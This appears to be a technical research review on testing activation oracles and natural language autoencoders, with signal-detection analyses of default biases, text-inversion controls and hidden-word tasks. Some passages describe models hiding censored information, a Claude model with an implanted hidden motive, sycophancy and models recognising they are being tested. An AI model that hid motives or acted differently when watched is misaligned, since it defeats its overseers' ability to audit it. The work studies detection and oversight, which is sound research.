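An oracle that responds mainly to the topic would answer "walk" for both kinds of rollout, but so would an accurate oracle if the target model leans towards "walk" throughout. Changing the distance to ten kilometers could separate the two explanations, provided the target model then answers "drive" from the start. An oracle that associates any car-wash question with "walk" should still answer "walk", while an accurate oracle should switch to "drive". An oracle that infers the answer from the distance should also switch, so detecting it would require two prompts with the same distance but different answers. A researcher could create these by adding an instruction to one prompt to always recommend driving.

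### What a change of wording changes

Jo chose the closed question after the open one, "What answer is this model going to give?", failed in three set-ups, even though the activations came from the answer itself. Before comparing three wordings on 16 rollouts, Jo set a pass mark of roughly 10. The oracle identified "walk" in 11 rollouts with the closed question, seven with "What is the model recommending?" and two with the open question, so only the closed question passed.

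These counts are hit rates, and a hit rate can rise because the oracle separates the cases better or because its default has changed. There is good reason to suspect the default here, because the open question allowed a third response, "no answer", that the closed question removed. In one set-up, Jo collected five answers per rollout to the open question, and in 10 of the 16 rollouts at least four of the five amounted to "no answer". A neutral baseline and a set of "drive" rollouts for every wording would show how much of the gain is sensitivity.

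Jo suspects that open questions about future answers are too unlike the oracle's training. Karvonen and colleagues trained it on yes-or-no classification questions, which are closer to a choice between "walk" and "drive". Jo concludes that a negative result from an oracle means nothing without a positive control for that exact wording. This seems right, and positive results call for the same caution, because a researcher who tries several wordings on rollouts that all end in "walk" and keeps the best will tend to select one that favors "walk". In this study, the neutral baseline showed that the chosen wording had no such bias.

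The oracle showed a bias towards "drive", which could be a bias towards that word or towards the option named last. Asking "drive or walk?" about the same neutral activations would distinguish the two explanations.

### A default of "No" and the dispute over sycophancy

A default answer can also hide a signal. In the sycophancy test by Bauer and colleagues, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83, so it separated the two kinds of response moderately well. Under equal variances, that AUC corresponds to a d′ of 1.35, and a well-placed threshold would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.75. If the test had equal numbers of both kinds of response, an accuracy of 0.50 to two decimal places implies a criterion of about 3 or higher, which is so strict that hardly any responses would cross it.

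In their blog post on the same work, Bauer and colleagues say that asking whether a response is "somewhat sycophantic" instead of "sycophantic" can easily change accuracy by 20 percentage points while the AUC stays relatively stable. This would be expected if the new wording mostly lowers t, because lowering t adds the same amount to every margin. At a d′ of 1.35, moving the criterion from 3 to 0.7 raises balanced accuracy from 0.50 to 0.70 without any gain in sensitivity.

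The post calls the default only "part of the problem" in the near-chance results of Jakkli and colleagues, while the paper attributes them largely to the default. But those results were AUCs: 0.60 for separating sycophantic rollouts from others over the full assistant turn, and 0.55 for predicting from the tokens just before the response whether the model would choose answer A or B. Their summary also gives a figure of around 0.55 for sycophancy.

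A misplaced threshold could have lowered these figures only if Jakkli and colleagues computed them from final answers instead of margins, and they don't state which they used. An oracle that flagged two of ten sycophantic rollouts and none of ten others would get an AUC of 0.60 from its answers. Its corrected d′ would be 0.94, which, assuming equal variances, corresponds to an AUC of about 0.75 from the margins. In that case, the default answer would account for more than half of the gap between 0.60 and 0.83.

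Sampling error could also account for much of the gap. Jakkli and colleagues found about 200 prompts on which a hint about the user's preference reliably flipped the model's answer, but they used only 20 prompts in the test. If each of the 20 contributed one rollout, the 95% interval for the AUC of 0.60 is about 0.35 to 0.85, which includes the 0.83.

The tests also differ, although both draw on Scruples, a dataset of ethical judgments about everyday situations. Jakkli and colleagues used activations from the middle layer of Qwen3-32B. Their sycophantic rollouts were hard cases, in which the model's reasoning defended the user's preferred answer without mentioning the user. They asked questions such as "Is the model biasing its answer?" Bauer and colleagues asked about sycophancy by name and, judging by the layer numbers they report, used a smaller model, probably Qwen3-8B. A trained probe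 reached an AUC of only 0.77 on Jakkli and colleagues' activations, even when tested on its own training data. Bauer and colleagues' oracle scored higher than that on its test without any training for the task, which suggests that their test was easier.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), the conference version of Jakkli and colleagues' work, reports that the oracles perform at or near chance on sycophancy and two other tasks. Bauer and colleagues have shown that a default answer can conceal a real signal on a different sycophancy test, but not that it did so on this one. Running the same oracle on both sets of rollouts and ranking them by margin would probably show whether it did.

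### Reversed questions in FLIPACT

An oracle that keeps answering "No" may need a lot of evidence to answer "Yes", or it may simply favor the word "No". Dong and colleagues separated these possibilities with FLIPACT, their test of when language models judge an action to be warranted. FLIPACT uses questions about written situations and doesn't involve an oracle, but the method also applies to oracles.

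A typical question describes a very dry room, states that the goal is to bring it back to normal, and asks whether using a humidifier is a wise choice. A fixed rule gives each question an evidence score from −3 to +3, according to how much closer the tool would bring the situation to its goal. A humidifier that adds two steps of moisture scores +2 in a very dry room and −2 in a dangerously wet one. The correct answer is "Yes" when the score is above zero. Dong and colleagues then fit each model's answers with

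probability of "Yes" = 1/(1 + e^(−a(score − τ)))

The slope a measures sensitivity, and τ is the score at which the fitted curve crosses one half. A positive τ means the model answers "Yes" less often than the rule warrants. With reasoning switched off, τ was positive for 18 of the 21 models with a well-determined τ.

To find out why, they repeated the questions on 16 models in three reversed forms, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "No" now favors using the tool. They recoded the answers so that τ always refers to the evidence for using it. A preference for "No" of size b makes a model more reluctant to endorse the tool under the original wording and more ready to endorse it under the reversed one. If τd is the threshold on the evidence itself, then

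τ (original) = τd + b

τ (reversed) = τd − b

so τd is the average of the two and b is half their difference. The table gives five of the 16 models.

| Model | "Yes" rate, original wording | τ, original wording | Threshold on the evidence (τd) | Preference for "No" (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-32B | 20% | 2.56 | −0.86 | 3.42 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18% | 3.07 | −0.17 | 3.24 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 2.62 | 2.04 | 0.58 |
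| gemma-2-27b | 25% | 2.50 | 2.80 | −0.30 |
| phi-4 | 36% | 1.45 | 2.19 | −0.74 |

GLM-4-32B and gemma-2-27b gave almost identical results on the original wording. When the question was reversed, GLM still answered "No", which now endorsed the tools it had rejected before, while Gemma switched to "Yes" and so continued to reject them. GLM and three Qwen3.5 models had seemed reluctant only because they favor the word "No". The other 12 models remained reluctant after correcting for this bias.

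The sizes are less certain than the signs because a threshold near or beyond 3 lies at the edge of the scores that the questions cover. The reversed questions also gave noisier results, and the fits to them failed for Qwen3-8B, the model behind the oracle in the car-wash study, so it is unclear whether the tendency of Qwen-based oracles to answer "No" comes from the underlying model. To check the method, Dong and colleagues applied it to a model that returns a probability instead of a word and so cannot be biased toward a word. They estimated b at −0.20 ± 0.24, which is consistent with zero.

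Researchers who question an oracle rarely have graded evidence scores, but they can make a similar split with the criterion c. Suppose an oracle answers "Yes" to "Is this response sycophantic?" for 33% of sycophantic responses and 3% of others. Asked "Is this response free of sycophancy?", it answers "No" for 94% of the sycophantic responses and 52% of the others. If we count that "No" as a detection, d′ is about 1.5 under both wordings. The criterion c is about 1.2 for the original question and −0.8 for the reversed one. The average, 0.2, is the threshold on the evidence, and half the difference, 1.0, is the preference for "No", so most of the oracle's apparent caution on the original question came from that preference.

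This calculation works only if d′ is similar under both wordings. An oracle that handles negation badly may lose sensitivity on the reversed question, and the difference in c then reflects both that loss and the oracle's word preference. Researchers should therefore compare the d′ values before interpreting the difference in c.

### Both orders of the options

With two named options, the order can matter as well. Donnelly and colleagues asked an oracle "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" and then repeated the question with the options swapped. Let the margin be the logit for "evaluation" minus the logit for "deployment", and let q be the oracle's preference for the option named first. The margin is then

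x + w + q with "evaluation" first

x + w − q with "deployment" first

where x is the evidence for "evaluation" and w is the preference for that word. Suppose the two margins for one rollout are 1.5 and −0.5. The oracle answers "evaluation" in one order and "deployment" in the other. The average margin is 0.5, which no longer contains q, and half the difference shows that q is 1.0.

Swapping the options does not remove a preference for a word, because the average still contains w. A preference for a word or for the first option does not affect an AUC computed from margins in a single order if it adds the same amount for every rollout. Averaging improves the AUC only when the preference for the first option varies between rollouts and acts as noise. Averaging helps more when the answers themselves are used, because a fixed q can be enough to determine them.

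Donnelly and colleagues tried 18 versions of the readout, combining three layers, two phrasings, and three ways of handling order (each order alone or the average of both). The version with the highest median AUC across four benchmarks, 0.632, used only the order with "deployment" first. Choosing the best of 18 versions by their results inflates its score. When the researchers switched off the oracle's trained weights and again chose the best of 18, the median AUC was 0.580, so the oracle's training had added little.

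The untrained model also gave a result that no constant preference can explain. With the version that worked best for the oracle, the untrained model's AUC on one benchmark was 0.196. Its margins separated the two kinds of rollout fairly well, but in the wrong direction, so something that varied between the rollouts must have reversed the ranking.

### The same number for every problem

Reversing a question does not help when the answer is a number, as in the arithmetic test where an oracle kept answering 10 or 12. Jakkli and colleagues gave the oracle activations from either the whole prompt or only the tokens that open the model's turn. When asked whether the model was about to produce a number, the oracle answered "the number 10" for all four problems in the published table. When asked what the model was planning to answer, it gave 12 for two of them and 123456789 for another. It did no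 better on 1 + 1. The default answer changed with the question put to the oracle, but barely with the arithmetic problem.

Such answers contain no usable information about the result, but the scores behind them might, since the correct number may still have stood high among the oracle's candidates, as Jakkli and colleagues acknowledge. A fair test of this has to allow for the fact that the oracle finds some numbers more probable than others on any input. One way is to take the log-probability of the correct number given the problem's own activations and subtract the average log-probability of that same number given the activations from other problems:

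gain = log₂ P(correct number | own activations) − average of log₂ P(correct number | other problems' activations)

If the oracle assigns 138 a probability of 0.2% on the problem whose result is 138, and 0.05% on every other problem, the gain is 2 bits, even though its answer is "10" each time. An average gain near zero over many problems would mean that the oracle's scores for the correct numbers do not depend on whether it receives the matching activations. The other problems should have results of similar size, because otherwise the oracle could show a gain just by distinguishing large results from small ones.

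The benchmark by Bauer and colleagues also includes a number task, but theirs asks for the numbers in an equation, given the target model's activations on that equation. An oracle could do well on it by recovering the prompt's contents, without access to any result that the model had computed but not yet written.

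## Testing whether an oracle reads the model's state or only its text

Suppose an oracle answers "yes" to "Is the model confused?" more often for confused rollouts than for clear ones, so its d′ is well above zero. A confused model also tends to write sentences such as "Maybe I missed a constraint", and the oracle may have reconstructed those words from the activations. Or it may have recognised the problem and inferred from its own knowledge that such problems confuse language models. In either case, a researcher could have got the same correct answers by reading the transcript.

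To find out which difference between cases with the property and cases without it accounts for the d′, we have to choose the cases without it (the noise condition) carefully. If both sets contain the same text, the oracle cannot tell them apart by text inversion. If the oracle's own knowledge favors the same answer in both, it can't use that knowledge to tell them apart either. When both are true, any remaining sensitivity comes from the target model's state.

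### When the text alone is enough

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) defines privileged information as information about a model that a researcher can get by inspecting its internal states but not by prompting it. The paper tests two methods in which a second language model, the verbalizer, describes a target model's activations in words. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbalizer to answer questions about the activations of a whole text, much like an activation oracle. Patchscopes needs no training. It inserts one token's activation into the verbalizer at each layer in turn, and counts as correct if any of the resulting answers is right.

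The questions came from a benchmark that earlier work had used to show that such methods work. The target model processes a text that mentions, say, the United States, and the verbalizer has to name that country's currency. Li and colleagues added a baseline in which the same language model received the text and the question but no activations. The table gives the average accuracy over six kinds of question.

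| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

The averages combine results that differ by task. On Llama, LIT was better at naming an athlete's sport (0.84 against 0.76) and worse at naming a dish's country (0.45 against 0.58). Even the better results are poor evidence of privileged information, because only the first 20 tokens of an answer counted and LIT is trained to answer briefly.

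LIT may still have used the target model's knowledge of currencies. The benchmark can't show whether it did, because the verbalizer has the same knowledge and can answer from the country's name alone.

However, a verbalizer does not receive the text, so Li and colleagues checked whether enough of the text could be recovered from the activations. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations at layer 15. They then gave the imperfect reconstructions to an ordinary Llama model, which answered the questions without any activations and averaged 0.64 accuracy, compared with 0.61 for LIT on activations from the same layer. Text inversion is therefore enough to explain LIT's whole score on this benchmark. When only one token's activation was available to invert, the best version of this method reached about 0.3, somewhat below Patchscopes, which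 made many attempts.

### Facts that only one of the models has learned

To separate the target model's knowledge from the verbalizer's, Li and colleagues invented people, each with a country of origin and five favorites, such as a food and a sport. They trained the target, but not the verbalizer, on biographies of these people.

In one version, the facts fit the stereotypes that go with each name, and LIT named the right country in 72% of cases, compared with 36% for the text-only baseline. The gap suggests that the activations contributed a lot, but LIT's accuracy fell to 3% in another version, where the researchers shuffled the facts among the people before training the target. LIT's answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones even when the activations came from the target trained on shuffled facts, so it was evidently guessing from the names.

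In a third version, the people, countries and foods were all made up, and both methods scored zero on every attribute. These scores are weak evidence about what the activations contain, because a verbalizer that has never seen an invented word may be unable to produce it even when the activation encodes it. Li and colleagues therefore trained the verbalizer on the invented facts too, and tested it on two target models, one that had learned the facts and one that had not. The results below are averages over the six attributes.

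| Target model | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Has learned the facts | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Has not learned the facts | 0.27 | 0.37 |

A verbalizer that reported the target's knowledge should have done much worse in the second row. If we count a correct answer as a "yes" and assume the questions in the two tests were equally hard, d′ for the target's knowledge is about −0.1 with either method.

The activations may have contained little to report, which is the experiment's weak point. A linear probe trained on activations from the target that had learned the facts averaged only 0.25, with up to ten possible answers per attribute. The verbalizers were also 8B models, and neither method was trained as extensively as the later activation oracles. But the experiment still shows that a verbalizer can give correct answers about facts the target model never learned.

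### The same words in a different state

The missing-information test in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* instead holds the words fixed by comparing the same 54 phrases, such as "No, because it's a", in complete and incomplete problems. Jakkli and colleagues also tested the oracle on the model's own reasoning about the incomplete problems.

| Problem | Tokens the oracle examined | Oracle reported missing information |
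|---|---|---|
| Complete | From the model's own reasoning | 59% |
| Incomplete | From the model's own reasoning | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete case | 57% |

The complete problems supply the false-alarm rate, and each of the other rows supplies a hit rate:

d′ with different text = z(0.78) − z(0.59) = 0.77 − 0.23 = 0.54

d′ with identical text = z(0.57) − z(0.59) = 0.18 − 0.23 = −0.05

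A study that compared only the natural rollouts would have reported modest sensitivity to missing information. With identical tokens, nothing is left of it.

The 0.54 is uncertain. If each percentage comes from 54 readings, its 95% interval runs from about 0 to 1.0, and the interval should be wider still because the phrases come from only 25 pairs of problems. The result for identical tokens is more reliable because each phrase serves as its own control. With one changed answer in 54, the true share of answers that change could be as high as 10%. Even if all of those changes were in the right direction, d′ would be below 0.3.

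The control holds constant the words that the oracle examined, but not the words before them. In the incomplete problems, the model's earlier reasoning was visibly confused, and later activations can contain information about earlier text. A positive result would have been ambiguous, because the oracle might have recovered that confusion from the activations. The negative result means that the oracle did not detect even the confusion. It also did not name the missing fact in any of the 54 cases.

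Two other explanations are possible. The activations at such bland phrases may contain no trace of the missing fact. A linear probe trained on the same activations could check this. Or the missing fact may have shifted the oracle's evidence without changing its answer. The phrases differ greatly, so that variation could hide a small shift, but comparing logit margins within each pair would reveal it. If the margin for "missing" were higher in 45 of the 54 incomplete cases than in their complete partners, the oracle would be sensitive to the state, or to the earlier text, despite giving the same answers.

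### Editing the reasoning before the probe

Jakkli and colleagues also studied moments when a model interrupts its reasoning to reconsider, usually with the word "Wait". The oracle gave a correct and specific reason in about 10% of 2,300 such cases. The rate fell to about 5% after they removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text.

They then took cases that the oracle had answered correctly and rewrote the earlier reasoning to give the model a different reason to reconsider, while keeping the tokens that the oracle examined the same. In one example, the model checks 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity, and the oracle's answer mentions algebraic identities. In the edited version, the model checks only the last digit, and the oracle's answer mentions uncertainty "beyond the last digit".

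| Oracle's answer after the edit | Cases |
|---|---|
| Changed to the new reason | 8 |
| Did not change | 5 |
| Changed to a wrong reason | 2 |

The oracle's question and the examined tokens were identical before and after each edit, so the eight correct changes show that the oracle uses the activations. But in all eight, the new answer repeated a keyword from just before the examined tokens. In the multiplication example, the words "units digit" came right before those tokens. The oracle apparently recovered text from outside the tokens it received.

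This doesn't prove that the oracle can only recover text, because the keyword was also the correct answer. A better edit would change an early step and leave the last few sentences unchanged, so that the nearby words no longer reveal the reason. Such edits may be hard to find. Many that Jakkli and colleagues tried made the model stop reconsidering or reconsider for an unrelated reason, so only 15 cases remained.

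The eight answers also show why the choice of text matters in a text-only baseline. A language model got 0 of 181 cases right when given only the examined tokens, and 51 when also given the user's prompt. The tokens-only baseline underestimates what text inversion can achieve, because an activation can encode words from well before its own token.

### Running the oracle without activations

An even simpler control is to ask the oracle the same question without injecting any activations. Jakkli and colleagues did this with Qwen3 models, which know facts about topics censored in China but lie about them or refuse to answer. They asked the oracle whether the target model was hiding information about Falun Gong, Tiananmen or the Uyghurs.

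The oracle detected censorship in 5 of 9 cases with activations and in 7 of 9 without them. An ordinary Qwen model that read the conversation detected it in 5 of 9. The sample is too small to show that activations made the oracle worse, but there is no sign that they helped. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3, so it has the same facts in its weights, and Jakkli and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning partly removed the censorship. A question such as "is the model hiding information about organ harvesting?" also gives the oracle the topic.

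If an oracle scores well without activations, the question and its own knowledge are enough to produce the answers. A drop in score when the activations are removed doesn't show that the oracle reads the model's state, because an oracle that only reconstructs the text from activations would also score well with them and badly without them. An empty placeholder is also unlike anything in the oracle's training, so it may change the oracle's default answer. Injecting activations from a different case avoids this second problem, as do the neutral baselines described earlier.

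### Secrets that are never in the text

The strongest evidence that oracles can read more than text comes from models with an implanted secret. Researchers fine-tune a model to keep a word hidden, then have the oracle read the model's activations at the token that opens its turn, before it has written anything. In a test by Bauer and colleagues, the oracle named the hidden word 47% of the time. Text inversion can't explain this, because the word isn't in the text. The oracle's own knowledge can't explain it either, if the oracle was made from a copy of the model without the secret.

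Success on models with implanted secrets may not carry over to ordinary behavior. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behavior in models without them and edited the prompts to measure what caused it. Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a randomNum function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

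They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behavior. In some runs it could also query an activation oracle or one of two other tools for reading activations. None of the tools helped. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, access to a tool changed the AUC by −0.012 to +0.004, depending on the tool and settings, and every confidence interval included zero.

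This comparison is stricter than one between an oracle and a text-only model, because Opus has the transcript in both conditions and any gain must come from what the tool adds. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned secrets are easy to find because they appear as concepts out of place in the conversation. An ordinary behavior is usually caused by something in the prompt, so an investigator learns little from seeing that thing mentioned in a tool's output. The investigator needs to know whether it caused the behavior, and the outputs rarely include that information. It is unclear how well any reader of activations could do on this test, since some effects may be unpredictable without running the edit.

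Weak steering, which adds a small amount of a chosen vector to a model's activations, gives a cleaner comparison than fine-tuning because it barely changes the text. When Jakkli and colleagues steered a model weakly with a "pirate" vector, its reply stayed almost the same. The oracle's output still mentioned "the mysteries of the sea", while a language model that read only the reply detected nothing. This is good evidence that the oracle is sensitive to the model's state, but it comes from a single concept and an easy case, since the researchers had added the concept to the activations directly.

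Bauer and colleagues tried to eliminate text inversion through training. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a target model's reasoning into two parts and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from its activations. Replacing the old system-prompt questions with these raised the oracle's chance-adjusted benchmark score from 0.244 to 0.310, the largest gain from any of their changes.

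That is encouraging, but Sonnet only judged that the questions were hard to answer from the text. To test this, each question could be given to a text-only model and discarded if the model answered it correctly. On a question about why a model was about to reconsider, even the original oracle did better than Qwen3-8B with the full text. The oracle scored 2.10 out of 5 with activations from the last 50 tokens, but only 1.26 with activations from the last token alone. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that their improved oracle still hallucinates frequently and that in many settings the written reasoning gives the same insight.

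### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles need training questions with known answers, and most known answers concern the text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training without questions. A verbalizer describes an activation in a few short paragraphs, and a second model, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The measure of success is

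variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction)/(average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

Their autoencoders explained 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance. A verbalizer could raise this score by copying the text, and the descriptions do sometimes quote it, although they are too short to reproduce a long context. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how much the text alone could explain by training a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens, with no description. It explained 0.64 of the variance. An autoencoder whose verbalizer received activations from 12 consecutive tokens explained about 0.8.

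Descriptions also contain confabulations, which are fluent but false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the input text and found that statements about the general theme were right more often than specific details. For instance, one description of a passage on Korean historical records included the name of a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims that recurred across neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. Researchers can catch false claims about the text by reading it, but they have no such check for claims about what the model was thinking.

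More training doesn't seem to solve the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in Claude models. Chen (2026) reports in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that unsupported details increased during training, and proposes a different training objective that curbs the increase. Bazzani and Mossing rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. Doing this briefly at the end of training improved accuracy, but doing it throughout made the descriptions vague.

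An accurate reconstruction doesn't show that a description is true, either. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, started one autoencoder from deliberately implausible descriptions. After training, 99.3% of its statements were still implausible, yet it reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one. The verbalizer and reconstructor only need to use the same mapping between words and activations, which need not match the words' ordinary English meanings.

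Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the descriptions against false alternatives. A language model wrote a true account of each conversation and several rivals with one or two details changed. A judge then had to pick out the true account. Its AUC was already 0.60 when the evidence came from the wrong conversation, because the wording of the accounts gave something away. Denamganaï therefore scores each kind of evidence by

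gain = (AUC − AUC with shuffled evidence)/(1 − AUC with shuffled evidence)

The gain was 92% to 100% with the transcript, but only 12% with the descriptions for Qwen2.5-7B, about 25% with those for Gemma-3-12B, and 19% with an activation oracle's answers. The descriptions were still good enough to identify which conversation an activation came from. A test that uses unrelated conversations as its noise condition would therefore make these readouts look far more informative than a test with closely matched alternatives would.

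The transcript has an advantage here because every question in the test can be answered from it. Denamganaï also asked whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, which the transcript does not show. A linear probe could detect this from the activations, but the verbalizer's descriptions never mentioned the hint.

Some uses of autoencoders need the controls described above. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the autoencoder's descriptions suggest that Claude recognised a test on 26% of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with under 1% of ordinary conversations. Those rates give a d′ of at least 1.7, but benchmark problems also look different from ordinary conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested. The descriptions changed in the expected direction on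 all six evaluations, including some where the model never mentioned a test.

In another experiment, agents investigated a Claude model with a hidden motive. They found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with an autoencoder, and in under 3% without one. The researchers had built the autoencoder from the misaligned model, so its verbalizer may have reported the motive from its own weights rather than from the activations it was given. This hardly matters for an audit, since a motive stored in the copy is also stored in the original, but it does matter for any claim about what the model was representing at a particular token. Giving the same verbalizer activations from an unmodified Claude model would help to distinguish the two sources.

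Whether information counts as privileged also depends on who reads the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge an author's age group, native language or historical period. Under almost all of 32 wordings, it was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. This information is privileged by Li and colleagues' definition, because prompting the model does not elicit it. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B was in either condition. The verbalizer that produced the descriptions may also have learned some of this skill in its initial training, when it imitated summaries written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. A fair control would train Qwen3-8B to write the same summaries from the text.

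### Choosing a noise condition

| Noise condition or baseline | What it rules out | What could still explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from unrelated text | A constant default answer | Topic, wording, or the oracle's knowledge of the topic |
| Same question, no activations | Answers based only on the question and the oracle's knowledge | Text inversion, or a default that changes when the input is empty |
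| A language model that reads the full text | Anything that this reader can infer from the text | Skills that the oracle has and the text reader lacks |
| Same examined tokens, different earlier text | Reconstruction of the examined tokens | Reconstruction of the earlier text |
| Same nearby text, different cause further back | Repeating a nearby keyword | Reconstruction of more distant text |
| Same oracle and questions, target model that lacks the knowledge | Answers from the oracle's own knowledge | Other effects of the target's extra training |
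| Same full text, with and without steering or fine-tuning | Text inversion | A general sign of the intervention, or a secret stored in the oracle's own weights |

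## Scoring free-text and many-option answers

An oracle that answers "Yes" or "No" has one threshold, so a single criterion describes its bias. With free-text answers, the oracle chooses among thousands of words and can have a separate bias for or against each one. For example, it may write "moon" readily and "song" almost never, regardless of what the activations contain.

A simple model gives every word w two terms:

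P(w) = e^(x_w + b_w) / (sum of e^(x_v + b_v) over all words v)

Here x_w is the evidence for word w in the activations, and b_w is the oracle's bias toward w when there is no relevant evidence. For a yes-or-no oracle, only the difference between b_Yes and b_No matters, but a free-text oracle has a separate bias for every word.

The sum in the denominator makes all the probabilities add up to 1, so a generic word can take probability from the right one. This is called surface form competition. Suppose the right answer is "moon" and the oracle gives "secret" 30%, "password" 15% and "moon" 10%, so it writes "secret". But 10% may be a hundred times what "moon" would get with other activations. If so, the oracle has strong evidence for the right word and still scores zero.

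### The hidden-word task

The standard test of free-text answers is Taboo, the hidden-word game from the previous section. Researchers fine-tune 20 copies of a model, each to give hints about one secret word, such as "gold" or "cloud". They prompt a copy with text such as "Hint me", give the copy's activations to the oracle, and ask the oracle, "What is the secret word in this text?"

The task rules out text inversion and also limits the score from constant answers. Each of the 20 words is correct equally often, so always giving the same answer is right at most 5% of the time.

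Karvonen and colleagues tested activation oracles on this task in 2025. Their oracle for Gemma-2-9B named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The score may still have been low because the activations gave the oracle little evidence, or because the oracle was biased toward other words.

Scores on this task vary a lot with the set-up. Bauer and colleagues report 46.6%. Torrielli and colleagues found that an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B got 41% right with activations from three quarters of the way through the target model, but 6% with activations from halfway through. Differences in score between papers are therefore weak evidence of which oracle is better.

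### Forced choice among 20 words

Torrielli and colleagues ran the task on four oracles, with 20 words, 100 prompts and three wordings of the question, which makes 6,000 readings for each method. In their forced-choice method, the software inserts each of the 20 words as the answer, adds up the log-probabilities that the oracle gives to the word's tokens, and picks the word with the highest total. The 20 scores, rescaled to add up to 1, also give a confidence for the chosen word. For free text, the confidence in the table is the probability of the word that the oracle wrote.

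| Oracle | Accuracy, free text | Accuracy, forced choice | AUC of confidence, free text | AUC of confidence, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

The AUC here measures how well the oracle's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, not how well the oracle tells one hidden word from another. The two AUC columns also cover different sets of right and wrong answers, because forced choice changes many answers.

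Forced choice is more accurate mostly because it excludes answers outside the list of 20 words. Between 98% and 100% of the wrong free-text answers named none of those words. They were "secret", "password" or "yes", or were blank. On the same readings, forced choice found the hidden word in 48% of cases for Gemma-2-9B and 32% to 40% for the others, compared with 5% for guessing. So in many cases the oracles had evidence for the right word even though their free-text answer was generic.

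Sampling more free-text answers doesn't recover all of this evidence. In 56% of readings with Gemma-2-9B, none of the 20 sampled answers named the hidden word, but forced choice found it in 30% of those readings. For Gemma-3-27B, the published figures imply that forced choice was wrong on about 15% of the readings that free text got right.

Forced choice requires a list of possible answers, which an auditor looking for an unknown objective doesn't have. It also always produces an answer from the list, so it would yield a secret word even for a model that has none.

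It also does not remove the preferences among the 20 words. A researcher could correct for those by taking each word's score and subtracting that word's average score on activations from models that hide other words. The same correction applies to the oracle that kept answering 10 and 12 to arithmetic problems.

### From accuracy to d′ with many options

An accuracy of 59% means something different with 20 options than with two. Signal detection theory can put both on one scale. Suppose each of m options gets a normally distributed score with a standard deviation of 1. The right option's mean is d′, the others' mean is 0, and the readout picks the highest score. If the right option scores x, it wins when the other m − 1 scores are all below x, which has probability Φ(x)^(m−1). Averaging over all values of x gives

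accuracy = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(m−1) dx

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. With two options this reduces to Φ(d′/√2), the formula for the AUC. With more, a program has to search for the d′ that gives the observed accuracy, or a reader can look it up in a table such as the one by Hacker and Ratcliff (1979), in *A revised table of d’ for M-alternative forced choice*.

An accuracy of 59% among 20 options corresponds to a d′ of about 2.1. A readout with the same d′ would be right 81% of the time among five options and 93% among two. The other three oracles have d′ values of 2.3, 1.9 and 2.0, so the four are closer in sensitivity than their free-text accuracies suggest.

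The formula doesn't apply to free text, where the number of options is unknown and many are generic. Entering Gemma-2-9B's 22% with m = 20 gives a d′ of about 1.0. That would mean forced choice doubled the oracle's sensitivity, even though both tests use the same oracle and activations.

The conversion also assumes independent scores and an unbiased observer, according to R Documentation's *d' for m-alternative Forced-choice*. An oracle biased toward certain words violates the second assumption. If every word is correct equally often on the test, this bias normally lowers accuracy, so the formula understates sensitivity. If the favored words are correct more often than the others, the formula can overstate sensitivity.

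### Using the whole confusion matrix

Unlike a hit rate for each word, a confusion matrix shows which words the oracle favors, because it also counts how often the oracle gives each word incorrectly. In this invented example, an oracle takes 100 readings from each of three models.

| Hidden word | Answers "moon" | Answers "leaf" | Answers "song" |
|---|---|---|---|
| moon | 90 | 8 | 2 |
| leaf | 45 | 50 | 5 |
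| song | 50 | 10 | 40 |

For each word, the hit rate comes from its own row and the false-alarm rate from the other two rows of its column.

| Word | H | F | z(H) − z(F) | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| moon | 90% | 47.5% | 1.3 | −0.6 |
| leaf | 50% | 9% | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| song | 40% | 3.5% | 1.6 | 1.0 |

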